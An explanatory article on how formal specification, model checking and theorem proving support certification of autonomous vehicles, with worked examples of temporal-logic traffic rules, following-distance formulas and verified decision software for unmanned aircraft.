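# Formal Specification and Verification in the Certification of Autonomous Vehicles

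## What certification requires and what a formal proof shows

Formal specification states in mathematical language what a computer system must do, and formal verification checks by machine that the system does it. Engineers have long used these techniques on software whose failure could kill people. Researchers now also apply them to autonomous vehicles, such as driverless cars, crewless vessels and aircraft with no pilot on board. They hope that a proof about a vehicle's software will help persuade an authority to let the vehicle operate. How much it helps depends on what the authority has to decide and what the proof establishes, which differ more than one might expect.

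### What the authority decides

Certification is the decision by an authority or accredited assessor that a vehicle or its software meets the requirements for a stated use. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate means that the system counts in law as "safe enough" and that the remaining risk is acceptable (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*), but it does not guarantee safety.

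For aircraft, the authority is a public agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* (Patchett, Jump and Fisher, 2015) explains that airworthiness rules require failures with worse consequences to be rarer. A minor failure may occur about once in a thousand flight hours, a major one once in 100,000, a hazardous one once in ten million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. A single aircraft would need some 114,000 years in the air to log a billion hours, so nobody can demonstrate the last figure by test flying. Manufacturers have to argue for it from an analysis of the design and, for software, from how rigorously they developed it.

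Certification takes time even for fairly conventional new aircraft. No electric air taxi had earned FAA type certification by the start of December 2026, according to AIN's *The year in eVTOLs* (2026). Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reported that FAA and EASA leaders would regularly review certification pathways and flight-deck automation.

Road vehicles are usually certified through type approval, in which an authority approves a model before the manufacturer sells it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. One of the two instruments, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for type approval that other participating countries recognise. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the other lets each country choose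 between type approval and self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle complies.

### The functions nobody had to certify

Older rules could omit a great deal because a trained person sat at the controls. Authorities certified the aircraft and licensed the pilot separately. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) points out that authorities assume a qualified and competent crew when they certify a piloted aircraft. Without a crew, the software has to perform functions for which the aircraft rules contain no requirement. The standard example is the duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft. A remote pilot does not remove the problem, because the radio link can fail, and the on-board software then has to make the decisions.

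Written requirements leave out much of what a pilot contributes. Fisher and colleagues observe that no rule obliges the operator of an aircraft to keep checking that it still has both wings. A human would notice if one were missing, but software would register some instability and might keep choosing manoeuvres that need two wings. They also cite a real case where an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, and the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

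They propose starting from the human driving licence, listing what examiners test and what they take for granted (common sense, a wish to stay alive), and turning both into requirements on the software. The tests do not always carry over. A written exam on the rules works for people because they cannot memorise everything and so have to understand some of it, but a program could store every answer without being able to apply any of them.

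### Specifications, models and proofs

A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with mathematically defined syntax and meaning. Formal verification shows, with machine support, that a model or program satisfies such a specification under stated assumptions. Validation is the separate job of checking that the specification or model captures what people need and matches the world. Patchett and colleagues give the usual shorthand that verification checks whether "we built it right" and validation checks whether "we built the right thing".

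Vehicles act on their surroundings, so a formal model also needs an environment model, which represents sensors, physics and other traffic. The results then go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The new UN rules rely on safety cases, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted that the draft emphasised a safety case over any single performance figure.

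Model checking is the most common kind of formal verification in this field. The engineer supplies a model of the system, or sometimes the program itself, and a property written in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time. The tool then explores every state the model can reach to check whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run from the starting state to the violation, which engineers can use for debugging. Large systems are hard to check because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so thirty variables allow more than a billion. Luckcuck and colleagues cite a model of a domestic robot for which each safety property took about ten gigabytes of memory to check.

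In theorem proving, the engineer writes definitions of the system, the axioms it relies on and a theorem stating that the requirement holds, then builds a deductive proof that a computer checks step by step. Because the argument is general, it can cover infinitely many states, such as every possible speed and distance. Anyone can run the finished proof again. Failure is less informative than in model checking, because when a proof gets stuck, the user has to work out whether the theorem is false or the argument is incomplete. This takes considerable expertise, which probably explains much of why theorem proving is used less than model checking. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found model checking in 130 of 181 papers and theorem proving in 18. They searched for both terms by name, so their counts don't show how either compares with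 methods they did not search for.

### A robot with a door

Suppose a delivery robot must never move while the door of its parcel compartment is open. A minimal model has four states, and the robot starts in state A.

| State | Robot | Door | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | parked | shut | B (a customer enters a code and the door opens) or C (the robot sets off) |
| B | parked | open | A (the customer shuts the door) or B (the door stays open) |
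| C | moving | shut | A (the robot arrives) or D (a customer enters a code and the door opens) |
| D | moving | open | B (the robot stops) or C (someone shuts the door) |

Temporal logic has an operator "always", written □, for what is true now and at every later moment, and an operator "eventually", written ◇, for what is true now or at some later moment. The requirement becomes

□ ¬(moving ∧ open)

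or in words: always, it is not the case that the robot is moving and the door is open.

The model checker starts at A and finds B and C. From C it reaches D, where the formula fails, and it returns the path A, C, D. In this path, the robot sets off with its door shut and a customer types in the code as it rolls past. The mistake is that the door software accepts a code while the robot is moving. The designer changes it so that a code has no effect unless the robot is parked, which removes the step from C to D. When the model checker is run again, it finds A, B and C, and every step from these three leads back to one of them. No sequence of steps of any length reaches D, so the formula holds.

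The first formula would also hold for a robot bolted to the depot floor. Fisher and colleagues make the same point about an automated air traffic controller that keeps the sky free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. To rule out a robot that never moves, the designer adds a second formula, □◇ moving, which means that at every moment the robot is either moving or will move later.

The repaired design does not satisfy this formula. The counterexample goes from A to B and stays in B for ever, because a customer has walked off and left the door open. (A violation of "eventually" has to end in a loop like this, since after any finite wait the event might still happen.) Unless the door is fitted with a motor, the designer can only add an assumption that customers eventually shut it. The tool then finds another loop, A, B, A, B and so on, in which customers open and shut the door endlessly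 and the robot never leaves. The formula holds once the designer also assumes that this does not go on for ever. It still sets no deadline, so a robot that waits a year before leaving would satisfy it. Requirements with time limits need a timed logic and a tool that supports one.

### What the proof leaves to the assessor

Like every result of formal verification, the result about the robot shows that a model satisfies a formula under certain assumptions. In symbols, this is M ⊨ A → φ, where M is the model, A the assumptions and φ the formula. An assessor who fully accepts the proof still has to ask whether the formula is the right one, whether the assumptions hold, and whether the built vehicle matches the model.

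Even a formula as simple as the robot's first one can be wrong. If "moving" means that the motor is running, a robot that rolls down a ramp with its motor off and its door open complies with the formula. Burton and co-authors call the difference between the behaviour people intend and the behaviour the specification describes the semantic gap. Checking the robot against the formula cannot reveal this gap.

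The assumptions about customers concern human behaviour, so the evidence for them has to come from observing people. The airworthiness figures make this harder. The rules require a rate of failure per hour, but a proof shows only that a property holds under certain conditions, so somebody has to estimate how often those conditions fail. Patchett and colleagues accept that verification has to work with abstractions of the real world and conclude that testing must follow to validate those abstractions.

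The model may not match the vehicle, because the table allows only one event at a time. If the real door and wheels have separate processors, a customer's code and the command to depart may arrive within the same few milliseconds. Each processor detects that the robot is parked and shut, both act, and the robot enters state D. The proof is still valid for the model, but it does not apply to this robot. Program model checking removes part of this problem by analysing the actual code instead of a hand-written model, but it is slower and does not address a stuck door switch.

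### The reality gap

Luckcuck and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the problem that models are never close enough to the real world to ensure that results transfer to it. Their survey of 63 papers published between 2007 and 2018 treats the environment as one of two difficulties facing autonomous robots of any design. Some of the researchers they reviewed verified a robot's decisions but left out the environment. Others assumed that the environment was static and known in advance, which is rarely realistic on a street. Probabilistic models allow for other people's unpredictable behaviour, but only behaviour the modeller has assigned a probability to.

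A coarse model can still be useful. The survey cites a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues reproduced 32 of 33 bugs from a robot's field tests in a low-fidelity simulation. This is encouraging, but the study concerns simulation rather than proof, and the bugs were already known.

The other general difficulty is evidence. Luckcuck and colleagues found that developers often produce too little of it, or produce it in a form that certification bodies cannot use, and that no standard guidelines help them choose a formal method. They add three difficulties that come from how engineers build particular robots. A decision-making program needs its own verification. A property proved for a group of ten robots may not hold when an eleventh joins. A robot that reconfigures itself may no longer match the system that was verified.

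### Which analysis suits which part

An autonomous vehicle senses its surroundings, interprets what it senses, decides what to do and acts. These four tasks differ so much that no single method covers them all.

Sensing mostly involves hardware and noise, which are assessed mainly through physical tests and statistics. Software can watch for some faults during operation. Fisher and colleagues, in their paper on self-certifying systems, give the example of a sensor that should report 20 times a second but drops to 10. They think a sensor that reports at the proper rate but delivers wrong data is often a harder case.

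A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data, usually handles interpretation, such as telling a pedestrian from a signpost. Learned components are the hardest to verify because nobody has written down the rules they follow. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) recommends pairing each with a governor, a component that stops incorrect outputs from reaching the rest of the system. Research on verifying learned components directly is growing from a small base. Azaiez and colleagues counted 31 papers that applied formal methods to a learned component, with at most six in any year.

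Decision-making is the part best suited to model checking, provided that engineers write it as explicit rules and goals. Fisher and colleagues divide it into following rules in normal situations and applying principles when a rule may have to give way, as when a car crosses to the wrong side of the road to pass an obstacle. Tools for verifying rule-following are well established, but they found only a few proposals for formally verifying how a system applies principles, and none for testing it.

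Action means steering, braking and thrust. The quantities involved change continuously, and differential equations describe the motion. Listing states one by one works here only with crude simplification, so theorem provers that can handle such equations are a better fit, along with the standard checks of control engineering.

Runtime monitors, which compare the vehicle's behaviour with a specification while it operates, can apply to any of the four. They are also one of the few ways to detect during operation that a design-time assumption has failed. This matters most where one part relies on another. As Luckcuck notes, a proof that the software always decides correctly assumes that the sensors are correct. Even if the software is proven to stop the car for every pedestrian it has detected, the car can still hit one that its camera missed.

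## The gap between intended and specified behaviour

A car can have perfect sensors and do exactly what its specification requires, yet still behave in a way that nobody wanted. This problem differs from a sensing failure, such as a camera missing a pedestrian.

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes the intentions on one side of this semantic gap as implicit and ambiguous, and the specification on the other as explicit and concrete. The paper, written by researchers in engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, argues that whatever widens the gap also makes it harder to say who deserves blame for an accident and who should compensate the victims.

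Some writers also use the term for the difference between the notations in which engineers design a system and those that a theorem prover accepts, and image recognition researchers use it for the difference between pixels and what a picture shows. Translation software can narrow a gap between notations, but it cannot supply a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

### Why driving resists complete specification

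Burton and colleagues name three root causes and illustrate them with a car that drives itself through a city with nobody ready to take over, which is Level 4 on SAE International's scale of driving automation.

The urban environment is one cause of this gap. Road users differ in size, speed and ability, and cities keep changing as new kinds of transport appear and people adapt to automated cars. A specification covering every kind of road user in 2010 would have left out rental e-scooters. Burton and colleagues conclude that nobody can write a complete specification of such an environment.

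The car's complexity adds to the difficulty. It needs several kinds of sensor, because each has weaknesses that the others offset. It also needs software that merges their readings, predicts what other people intend and picks the action with the least overall risk. The car's designers may be unable to predict what it will decide in a given situation.

The remaining cause is the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Without a driver to exercise judgement, the specification has to cover every situation, including those where the car cannot reach a completely safe state. Burton and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the lane beside a solid centre line. Drivers often cross the line illegally to keep traffic moving. A car that obeyed the law might surprise the drivers behind it and cause a rear-end collision. They think designers can learn more from cases like this than from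 the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whom a runaway vehicle should kill, because designers would make the car drive cautiously enough to avoid trolley dilemmas.

The main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, does not help much here because it covers only hazards from malfunctions, and a car that perfectly carries out a bad specification has not malfunctioned. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the intended function was inadequate. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains that developers following the newer standard search for "triggering conditions", situations that reveal such inadequacies, and argue that those still undiscovered are rare enough. The standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical threshold for "rare enough".

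### Learning instead of specifying

A neural network can learn from examples what pedestrians look like, so engineers do not have to derive a specification of a pedestrian. They do have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, and Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect. In their example, a network can give an 83% probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it can put the probability of a person at 26% and that of a road sign at 67%. Engineers also find it hard to work out why the output changed.

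Showing that a machine-learned component behaves as intended may well be as hard as writing a specification for it. Engineers need some statement of the intent to compare the behaviour with, and they used machine learning because they lacked one. A set of labelled test pictures is a partial statement, because it fixes the right answer only for those pictures. Formal verification of neural networks has the same problem. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small change to a picture leaves the network's answer unchanged, but they have no formal definition of "pedestrian" with which to prove that the answer is right.

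### What the remedies cost

The remedies that Burton and colleagues found in use all reduce what the system has to do. Developers restrict the operational design domain (ODD), the places and conditions in which the car may drive itself. A motorway system may work only on certain stretches, in good weather and without overtaking, and a city system only inside a mapped area for which the developer has validation data. These restrictions make the car less useful. Narrowing the ODD removes situations in which specification errors might matter, provided that the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain, but it does not detect the errors themselves, and any ambiguous rule that applies inside the domain remains.

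To manage complexity, developers confine machine learning to well-defined tasks, check its output against other sensors and plan to have traffic lights transmit their status by radio. These measures make the learned parts easier to validate but add components and cost. Developers also leave some decisions to a supervising driver, or avoid difficult ones by having the car pull over when a situation is ambiguous. Both approaches restrict what the car can do, and the decision to pull over can itself go wrong.

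Burton and colleagues expect developers to keep amending specifications after launch and to relax the restrictions as evidence builds up. In 2019 they saw no consensus on how to close the gap. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, still describes gaps between the assurance available for AI-based autonomous systems and for conventional safety-critical ones. It identifies extensions to existing methods that, in combination, "may go some way" to reducing them.

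### Rules for people

Traffic law sets out how drivers should behave, but not precisely enough to serve as a ready-made specification for autonomous vehicles. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) points out that Britain's Highway Code would still be ambiguous if "autonomous system" replaced "driver" throughout. In a human driving test, the examiner interprets the code and watches for violations. Much of the law also relies on standards such as "reasonable care", whose meaning changes with social norms. Engineers at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, responded to this vagueness by writing their own mathematical definition, responsibility-sensitive safety.

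Exceptions cause as much trouble as vague terms, because they have to be settled rule by rule and country by country. Adding "unless necessary to avoid harm" to every rule would let the car cross the solid line, but it would also create exceptions that the law may not allow. Fisher and colleagues report that, when they wrote, German law did not allow a driver to exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation, on the ground that nobody should endanger one life to save another.

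The broadest standard is used to decide whether a car may drive itself. In Great Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles aimed at safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also holds a person who has stopped being the "user-in-charge" of a self-driving car to what one could reasonably expect of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances", but no list of those circumstances exists.

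The Department for Transport published draft principles for self-driving vehicles in June 2026, in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which ran until 9 September (Bourne, 2026, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). When an earlier government proposed the standard of a careful and competent driver, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it, and many asked what it meant. The department asked again in 2025 and got no clear definition. Most people instead described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly, so the department based its ten principles largely on behaviours. One is that self-driving vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner", which an engineer cannot turn into a formula without deciding who should be able to predict what. The department rejected a numerical target, partly because Britain has too few automated vehicles to measure against one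 and partly because collision figures arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. The consultation also mentions that the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a definition that identifies suitable drivers but does not describe how they drive.

The British law also differs from a temporal-logic formula in that it tolerates some risk of infraction. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "legally" if it has "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", whereas a formula that begins with "always" allows no infractions. If the formula forbids crossing a solid line, a car that does so once in a million miles violates it but may well satisfy the Act. Proving the formula would therefore exceed the Act's requirement for that one rule, but it would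 not show that the car drives carefully in general.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Researchers have nevertheless formalised a fair number of traffic rules. They usually write the logical skeleton of a rule first and then give each term in it a measurable meaning. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, survey this work and offer a simple example. If a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the pavement:

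□ (on road → (slowing U on pavement))

The operator U means "until". Even this formula departs from the intended behaviour in two ways. In standard temporal logic, "p until q" also requires that q eventually happens, so if the pedestrian never leaves the road, the car violates the formula however carefully it drives. And if "slowing" means that the speed is falling, a car that has already stopped for her violates it too. An engineer who notices these faults can repair them by using a weaker "until" and by counting a stationary car as slowing.

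Linear temporal logic (LTL) deals only with the order of events. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so a rule can require a car to slow down and stop within five seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Mehdipour and colleagues found to be the preferred choice for traffic rules, also handles measured quantities such as speed. Both MTL and STL can supply a score for how well a run satisfies a formula. For a 50 km/h limit, a car that peaks at 47 km/h scores +3 and one that peaks at 52 km/h scores −2. Planning software can then search for a plan with a higher score. But the scores for different rules are not directly comparable, and the logic does not determine whether exceeding the limit by 2 km/h is worse than passing a cyclist 20 centimetres too close.

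Somebody therefore has to rank the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues suggest, for example, that keeping clear of pedestrians might take priority over staying in lane, and staying in lane over obeying the speed limit. They found few studies that deal with competing rules and no consensus on how far automated vehicles should follow such rules.

Defining the terms also requires legal choices. In one formalisation of German rules for dual carriageways, "accelerates" means an acceleration above a fixed limit, which the engineer has to choose. Another, for motorways, draws on court decisions as well as the German regulations and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many countries' traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) instead describes a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" that uses timed automata, which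 are state diagrams with clocks.

Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, formalised the German overtaking rule in the theorem prover Isabelle. The rule says that, when a driver moves into the left lane, "no following road users shall be endangered". The driver must also return to the right lane "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the vehicle being overtaken. Rizaldi first wrote these requirements in LTL without defining the terms, and then consulted legal experts, who interpreted all three requirements in terms of safe distance. On their reading, a driver endangers a following vehicle by moving over without leaving it a safe distance, and obstructs the overtaken vehicle by leaving too little distance to it. "As soon as possible" means the earliest moment at which the distance to the overtaken vehicle is safe.

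This reading is sensible for software that plans a car's path, but Rizaldi acknowledges others. The Vienna Convention also mentions noise, dust and smoke, and the Highway Code warns that litter thrown from a car could endanger motorcyclists. A car could therefore satisfy the formula and still blind a motorcyclist behind it with dust.

Isabelle is useful here because its logic can define distances, lanes and vehicle positions as well as the rule itself. Rizaldi used it to verify a function that determines whether a car is inside a lane, across a boundary or off the road. The calculations use intervals instead of single rounded numbers, so that rounding errors cannot make an unsafe distance pass as safe. The current definitions cannot represent a lane with a 90-degree turn, although Rizaldi suggests splitting such a lane into pieces.

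### One rule, two formulas

The Vienna Convention requires a driver to keep a "sufficient distance" from the vehicle ahead, enough to prevent a crash if that vehicle were to "suddenly slow down or stop". Rizaldi mentions a verification study that assumed a distance of five metres, with no guarantee that this was safe.

Let v be the speed of the following car, b its hardest braking and r its reaction time. The car travels v·r before it starts to brake and v²/2b while braking. Let u and c be the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. It travels u²/2c before it stops. One version of the rule is

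□ (gap > v·r + v²/2b)

so that the following car can always stop before the point where the rear of the front car is now. The other version takes into account that the front car also needs room to stop:

□ (gap > v·r + v²/2b − u²/2c)

Both gaps have support in the law. The Convention's word "stop" favours the longer gap, because a car that hits a stationary lorry stops almost at once. The German rule, which *SanDRA* (2025) gives in English, favours the shorter gap, because it refers only to a vehicle ahead that "brakes suddenly", and a braking car keeps moving for a while.

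Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the following car takes one second to react. The longer-gap formula requires about 86 metres and the shorter-gap formula 30, so a car following at 50 metres satisfies only the shorter-gap formula. If the front car brakes as hard as it can, the two cars stop 20 metres apart. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the following car hits it at about 87 km/h. Whether 50 metres is "sufficient" depends on whether the law is meant to cover pile-ups, which its wording does not make clear.

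The shorter-gap formula also has a mathematical flaw: it compares only where the two vehicles stop, and they can collide before then. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second, which can brake at 10 metres per second squared, is behind a lorry travelling at 20 metres per second, which can brake at only 4. The formula requires a gap of 25 metres. With a gap of 26, the car's calculated stopping point is one metre behind the lorry's, but the car hits the lorry about two and a half seconds after the lorry starts to brake, while both are still moving.

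Rizaldi's proof deals with this possibility. It defines a collision as any moment when the front of one car and the rear of the other are in the same place, and splits the problem into five cases according to where the cars stop. When the following car stops short of the front car's original position, Isabelle confirms that no collision occurs. When it would stop at or beyond the front car's final position, a collision is certain. The hardest case is the one in the lorry example, where the stopping points look safe but the outcome depends on speeds and braking along the way. *SanDRA* assumes that the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the one behind, in which case safe stopping points are enough to rule out a collision. This assumption requires a longer gap. If the engineer assumes that the lorry can brake at 10, the required distance rises from 25 metres to 55.

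A theorem prover can detect the error about stopping points because the error is mathematical, but it cannot show which of the two readings of "sufficient" is intended, since each leads to a valid theorem about a different requirement.

Both formulas also count it as a violation when another driver cuts in and leaves too short a gap, even though the car behind did not cause it. The German text says the distance must "generally" be large enough, which lets a court make allowances. To do the same in a formula, the engineer has to specify how quickly the car must restore the gap, but the rule gives no figure.

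### Checking a specification before using it

Engineers have several ways to look for such faults before they verify anything. One is a consistency check, in which a tool searches for a behaviour that satisfies all the formulas at once. If none exists, the requirements contradict each other. Suppose one formula forbids a car to cross a solid line and another requires it eventually to get past any obstacle, on a road where it can only do so by crossing the line. The tool reports no conflict, because a journey without obstacles satisfies both formulas. It reports one only when the engineer adds the assumption that an obstacle blocks the lane at some point. Consistency checks therefore work best with a good list of difficult situations, and they cannot detect a missing rule.

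A consistency check would not have flagged the two distance formulas either. Any gap that satisfies the longer requirement also satisfies the shorter one, so a specification that contains both is consistent. An engineer would learn more by asking the tool for a situation that one formula permits and the other forbids. The tool might return the car at 50 metres, and the engineer could take that case to a lawyer. But someone must first suspect that the law has two readings and write a formula for each.

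Software can help with the translation, up to a point. Fisher and colleagues (2020) examined ARSENAL, a tool that converts requirements in ordinary English into LTL. They noted that it had difficulty with different ways of expressing negation and that its inputs seemed to follow simple "if" and "when" patterns. They called it hopeless to expect the algorithms of the time to produce a clean, complete specification from existing standards. Research has advanced since then. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and cites TR2MTL, which uses a large language model to write traffic rules in MTL. Even a better translator has to produce one formula for "sufficient distance", and its choice may be harder to notice than a human's.

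Structured requirement languages restrict what the engineer can write. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts sentences in limited English with set places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, such as "when frontBrakes the planner shall within 1 second satisfy braking". It converts each sentence into temporal logic and helps the engineer see which behaviours the formula allows. This is useful because, as Sogokon and colleagues note, practitioners find logical notation counter-intuitive and industry still relies mostly on careful prose. A language like FRET's is good at exposing a missing condition or a vague deadline, but it also accepts requirements that are precise and unsafe, such as staying five metres behind the car in front regardless of speed.

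Only people can detect that kind of error. Lawyers can say which reading of a rule a court would probably accept, and experienced drivers or pilots can describe unwritten exceptions. Rizaldi's account of "endangered" depended on such advice. But reviewers tend to consider only the situations they can imagine, lawyers disagree with one another, and a later judgment may overturn a reading that everyone accepted when the car was designed. Few lawyers read temporal logic, so review also works better when the formula comes with worked examples.

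### Regulating decisions in layers

Fisher and colleagues distinguish following rules from applying principles as part of a wider framework for engineers and regulators. The framework has a reactions layer for low-level control, such as an autopilot's, a rules layer for explicit rules, such as the rules of the air, and a principles layer for exceptional situations, in which a pilot would rely on airmanship.

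For the car at the solid line, this means the rule can stay simple. The engineer does not have to list every exception in it, because the decision to depart from the rule belongs to the principles layer. An assessor can then check separately whether the car follows the rule in normal conditions and why it departs from it in others. Fisher and colleagues consider the reasons important. A car that speeds because this seems the only way to avoid a crash has a different fault, if any, from a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit stored. An assessor cannot tell the two apart from recorded speeds alone.

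Fisher and colleagues also want regulators to state which rules a system must obey, what overall result they expect and which outcomes would be bad, including things so obvious to a human operator that no regulation mentions them. In their view, regulators should also say how busy the system will be, for instance how many aircraft an automated controller must handle and how long a flight may wait for clearance. These figures would rule out the controller that grounds every aircraft. Fisher and colleagues suggest that software may need separate standards, because the present ones leave so much to human interpretation.

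The layers make the gap easier to locate but do not close it. An engineer still has to specify a test for when a situation is abnormal enough for the car to set a rule aside. If the test is too strict, the car waits behind the obstacle indefinitely, and if it is too loose, the car breaks rules it should have kept. Principles such as "minimise harm" are also vaguer than the traffic rules they override. Fisher and colleagues explicitly leave open what makes a decision good, and in 2020 they considered formalising broad ethical recommendations out of reach.

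## Checking decision software against the rules of the air and the road

Once a traffic rule is written as a formula, engineers can check whether a vehicle's decision software obeys it. The software receives reports based on sensor data, such as "aircraft ahead" or "lane clear", and chooses among a small number of actions, while other components work out the exact steering and thrust. Because the choices are few and distinct, a model checker can often explore all of them.

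Researchers at the University of Liverpool and their partners checked the decision software of a simulated unmanned aircraft against the Rules of the Air. Pilots have to follow these rules, so the researchers reasoned that proving the software makes the choices the rules require would be one piece of evidence that it can do the pilot's job.

### Three rules and two programs

The UK's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and some depend on likelihood or what another pilot intends. Webster, Fisher and colleagues therefore started with three fairly clear rules in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011). An aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, make any turns near an aerodrome to the left unless told otherwise, and have permission before it taxis. The two turning rules can conflict, which made them a good test.

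The team wrote the decision software twice. One version was a set of if-then reactions in the modelling language of Spin, a widely used model checker, which checked each rule in milliseconds. The other was in Gwendolen, a programming language for rational agents, and each check took minutes or hours. The team still preferred Gwendolen for its later work, mainly because it was easier to connect to a flight simulator. The Gwendolen version also provides better evidence because the program being checked can itself run as the aircraft's decision software, which makes this program model checking.

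A Gwendolen program consists of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's database, such as "altitude(1000)", and a goal is an entry for something the program must achieve. Each plan has a triggering event, a guard, which is a condition on the current beliefs and goals, and a list of deeds. In one of the aircraft's plans, the event is the arrival of a fuel reading and the guard is that the program has been waiting for one since landing. The deeds are to stop waiting for fuel, ask the navigation system for the position and start waiting for that. A program's intentions are the deeds it has committed to carrying out. An assessor who wants to know why the aircraft turned can look up which plan ran and which beliefs satisfied its guard.

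To see whether model checking would catch a realistic mistake, the team removed collision avoidance's priority over navigation. Near an aerodrome, the faulty aircraft would start turning right to avoid oncoming traffic and then turn left to follow its route. The model checker found the fault when it checked the head-on rule.

The team also made the software allow for what the other pilot is about to do. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably starting a left turn, and an aircraft that turned right, as the rule requires, could fly into its path. The new version turns left instead. Because the original formula forbids this, the team replaced it with three, for an oncoming aircraft that intends to turn right, intends to turn left or gives no sign. The software satisfied all three. The exception is sensible, but the team wrote both the exception and the formula that permits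 it. Model checking cannot establish whether an exception is justified or merely convenient, so an assessor would have to approve the new formulas separately.

### How Agent JPF runs the program

The model checker for the Gwendolen version was Agent JPF, an extension of Java PathFinder, which NASA developed to check Java programs. Java PathFinder runs the program itself and checks the property after each step. When more than one thing could happen next, for example because a sensor might or might not report an intruder, it follows one branch, then goes back and follows the others.

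Agent JPF adds an interpreter for agent languages, so the tool runs a Java program that runs the agent. This double layer probably explains much of the waiting time. The tool also extends temporal logic with operators for the agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A), so an engineer can write formulas about why the software acts as well as what it does.

### Three written rules, one formula

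Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), applied the method to a larger agent, the Executive. The Executive guides a simulated aircraft through 11 phases of flight, from waiting on the ramp to taxiing at the destination. It polls seven subsystems in turn, including air traffic control, fuel, navigation, a route planner and a detect-and-avoid sensor. Polling prevents the subsystems from flooding the Executive with messages and reduces the number of states to check.

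The team wrote 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and 15 came from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot but not spelled out in the rules. One airmanship property requires the Executive to stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete, because software, unlike a pilot, might well carry on unless told to stop.

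The main collision-avoidance property is

□ (B intruderAircraft → ◇ B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

The formula means that whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe it is in the emergency-avoidance phase. Webster and colleagues used the same formula for three rules, each time relying on other parts of the aircraft to cover what the formula leaves out.

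| What the written rule requires | What has to be true besides the formula |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft that approach head-on must each turn right | The planner's avoidance route goes to the right |
| The commander must take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, even with clearance from air traffic control | The design gives the Executive no other measure to take |
| No aircraft may fly so close to another as to create a danger of collision | The sensor detects every intruder, and the planner's routes avoid other aircraft |

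Using a single formula for three rules is reasonable in this design, because the Executive helps avoid a collision only by changing phase. But most of what the rules require depends on components that the model checker did not examine. If a sign error made the planner steer left, the aircraft would break the head-on rule and the proof would still be valid.

The formula also has beliefs on both sides of the arrow, so it still holds if the sensor misses an intruder and the aircraft flies straight on. Webster and colleagues assumed that the sensors are always accurate. They note that model checking can also handle inaccurate sensors, but their study does not cover this.

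As in the delivery robot's second formula, "eventually" sets no deadline. Suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined 300 knots and the sensor detects the intruder when it is 20,000 feet away. They will meet in about 40 seconds, but an Executive that took a minute to change phase would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues suggest using a real-time model checker, such as Uppaal, to add a time limit. They also mention a rule that an aircraft must clear the landing area "as soon as it is possible", which has no obvious translation into "always" and "eventually".

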